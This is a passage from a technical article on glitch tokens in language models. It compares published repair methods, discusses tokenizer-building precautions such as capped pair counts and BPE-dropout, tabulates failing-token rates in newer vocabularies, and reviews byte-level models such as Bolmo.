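Differences between models can't fully explain the gap either, because the two papers report different results for GlitchCleaner on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Fan and colleagues found that it repaired 95.1% of the tokens on their list, while *GlitchPatch* reports 68.1%. The *GlitchPatch* list includes partial-character tokens, which Fan and colleagues left out, but Llama 3.1 has only 1,224 of them. Excluding them would raise the lower rate to about 72% at most, and only if GlitchCleaner had fixed none of them. Much of the remaining gap may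 be because Fan and colleagues used the same prompt for training and testing. The *GlitchPatch* researchers may also have chosen settings that suited GlitchCleaner less well.

Fan and colleagues applied the repair percentages from the original GlitchProber paper to their own token lists without rerunning the repair test. Their lists were shorter for some models. For Llama 2 they counted 4,743 glitch tokens instead of 6,425, mostly because their prompt already contained the start of the answer.

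Repairing Yi 6B with GlitchProber cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.7% to 11.2%. The other four models' scores changed by less than two percentage points. A simple version of GlitchProber also slowed Llama 2 from 66 tokens a second to 12, far more than the 9.2% delay reported in *GlitchPatch*. The slowdown evidently depends heavily on how a developer implements the method.

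The only direct comparison of all four methods seems to come from researchers who developed two of them. Tang and Qi are listed first on both the GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch papers. The evidence for GlitchPatch is still fairly good, because it did best on every model and on tasks that none of the methods had trained on, but the size of its lead is less certain.

### Building a better vocabulary

Developers training a new model can prevent many glitch tokens. The simplest precaution is to build the tokenizer from a sample of the model's own training text, taken after all cleaning and filtering. Any filter that removes counting threads or repairs mojibake should run before BPE counts the pairs. The same program should also handle line breaks and spaces in both the tokenizer sample and the training text, which would probably have prevented Yi's tokens with a stray *n*.

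A developer can then run the finished tokenizer over the training text and count how often each token occurs. This takes little extra computation, because the text has to be tokenized anyway, and it reveals unused tokens before training starts. Land and Bartolo also recommend looking for undertrained tokens after small test runs. A test run can reveal faults that the count misses, such as a software update that changes how the training program splits text.

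Matching the two texts doesn't help if one page in both of them repeats a string thousands of times. BPE could limit how much each document contributes to a pair's count. If the pair occurs *c_d* times in document *d*, and *k* is the limit, the capped count is

$$C = \sum_d \min(c_d,\,k)$$

With a limit of 10, the 98,304 copies of *ÃÂ* that came from one apostrophe on archive.org would count as only 10. Such a limit would also stop one PHP project or one file of dummy text from filling the vocabulary with its own names. It would be less effective against Reddit usernames, which are spread over many pages, unless it applied to the whole website. But some repetition is useful. A program's most common function name may be worth a token even if it comes mainly from a few large projects.

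Leftover fragments need a different remedy, because they come from ordinary words. Deleting their merge rules would cause the *Infrastructure* problem. A tokenizer can instead keep the merge as an intermediate step and split any fragment that remains at the end. The same split fixed only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in finished models. It should work better if the developer introduces it before training, because the model then learns from text split in the same way. Removing fragments also leaves room for more useful tokens, but it is hard to decide which fragments are useless in every language.

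Another approach is to keep the fragments and give the model more examples of them. BPE-dropout, introduced in 2020, randomly skips some merges during training, so the model sees the same word split in different ways. For instance, if the tokenizer skips the last merge in *·practitioner*, the fragment *·practition* becomes a separate token. Words containing this fragment appear in so many OpenWebText files that splitting even one occurrence in twenty at this point would produce more than 1,200 examples of the fragment, which otherwise appears as a separate token in only 13 files.

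*GlitchPatch* cites BPE-dropout as a way to make models more tolerant of unusual tokenizations in general, so BPE-dropout might also make later repairs more effective. But skipping merges splits the text into more tokens, so training takes more compute. BPE-dropout also can't help with a string such as SolidGoldMagikarp if it never appears in the training text.

### Newer vocabularies

There is little evidence that developers are now producing much cleaner vocabularies. *GlitchPatch* tested models from different years in the same way, and the share of tokens they could not repeat was similar:

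| Model | Vocabulary size | Tokens that failed repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 7.8% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 248,320 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 8.3% |

The Mistral and Llama models are from 2024 or earlier, and the others are from 2026. Qwen3.8 has a lower share of failing tokens than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests some progress. But the newer vocabularies are larger, so the number of failing tokens has grown, from about 3,100 in Mistral 7B to about 21,700 in Gemma 4 31B.

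A new version of a model can have fewer glitch tokens even if its vocabulary hardly changes. Fan and colleagues counted 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral 7B but only 1,020 in version 0.3, which has almost the same vocabulary. They attribute the drop to more training data covering a wider range of text. Developers who can't replace a vocabulary may therefore be able to partly fix the problem by training on more text from more varied sources.

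### Models that read bytes

A more radical solution is to drop the large vocabulary and train the model directly on bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, and nearly all of those that occur in valid text are common. A username that never appears in the training data is still a sequence of familiar letters, so the model encounters no unfamiliar token.

The main obstacle is length, because a text has on average at least four times as many bytes as tokens, and a standard transformer would need far more computing power to process them. Recent byte models therefore group the bytes inside the model. A small network reads the bytes, another part marks where each group ends, and the large transformer processes one combined representation per group. A second small network then uses the results to predict individual bytes.

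Until recently, developers had to train byte-level models from scratch, and few wanted to repeat the enormous effort that had gone into the best token-based models. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) showed how to convert existing token-based models into byte-level ones. *Nature* published the work in October 2026 as "Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes".

They converted two open models, Olmo 3 7B and OLMo 2 1B, in two stages. First they trained the new byte-reading parts to reproduce the original model's behaviour, then they trained the whole converted model. This took 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pretraining run.

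An ordinary tokenizer places token boundaries based partly on the text that follows, so it splits *Hello Wor* differently if the next letters are *ld*. Earlier byte models had to place each boundary using only the preceding bytes, so they could not reproduce a tokenizer's boundaries exactly. Minixhofer and colleagues' model also uses later bytes to place boundaries in a prompt. When it generates text, it predicts the boundaries along with the bytes.

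The 7-billion-parameter Bolmo did much better than the original Olmo 3 at tasks involving individual characters, and sometimes better at programming. It came close to the original on other tasks. It also scored 16.5 percentage points higher on science and mathematics than BLT, an earlier byte model of the same size trained from scratch. Bolmo can reuse the original model's post-training without further training.

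Other groups are also trying to reduce the computing power that byte models need. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I*, a company report from October 2026, describes a byte model that used a tenth of the computing power and data to match an open token-based model with 3 billion parameters. The two models were trained separately, so some of this gain may come from differences in data quality rather than from reading bytes.

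Researchers at Meta and the University of Washington use a large token-based model to teach a smaller byte model, according to henry (2026), in *Meta新研究：字节模型蒸馏后，天花板破了*. They convert the teacher's predictions from tokens to bytes. For the first byte of the next token, the probability of a value *x* is the total for all tokens that start with it:

$$P(x) = \sum_{v \text{ starts with } x} P(v)$$

Llama 3 8B, the teacher in the experiment, produces 128,256 probabilities at each position, too many to store in full for a large body of text. A byte model needs little more than 256. Extrapolating from smaller training runs, the researchers predict that with enough training, the byte model would average four percentage points higher in accuracy than a student trained on tokens.

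Despite this progress, byte models are still uncommon. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that every leading language model still used tokens. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release about the *Nature* paper, says byte models are not yet a viable alternative in practice.

Models that read bytes avoid the faults that come from a large learned vocabulary, such as leftover fragments, tokens for forgotten usernames, and mismatches between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. Some byte models store extra embeddings for longer byte sequences, which could bring back a milder form of the problem. A byte model converted from a token-based model might also inherit the original's errors, because the first stage of its training rewards it for behaving the same way. No published work seems to have tested this, although it would be easy to run a converted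 model on the original's list of glitch tokens.

The model can still produce invalid UTF-8, because it writes every character outside ASCII one byte at a time. Scripts that need two or three bytes per character also remain at a disadvantage compared with English.

Training on bytes instead of tokens does not repair garbled text. A byte model trained on *cafÃ©* learns that spelling just as a token-based model does, and a replacement character contains no more information when the model reads its three bytes separately. Mojibake may even require more computation in a byte model, because *Ã©* takes twice as many bytes as *é*. Developers of byte models therefore have as much reason as anyone to run ftfy over their corpus and re-extract damaged pages from the original files.
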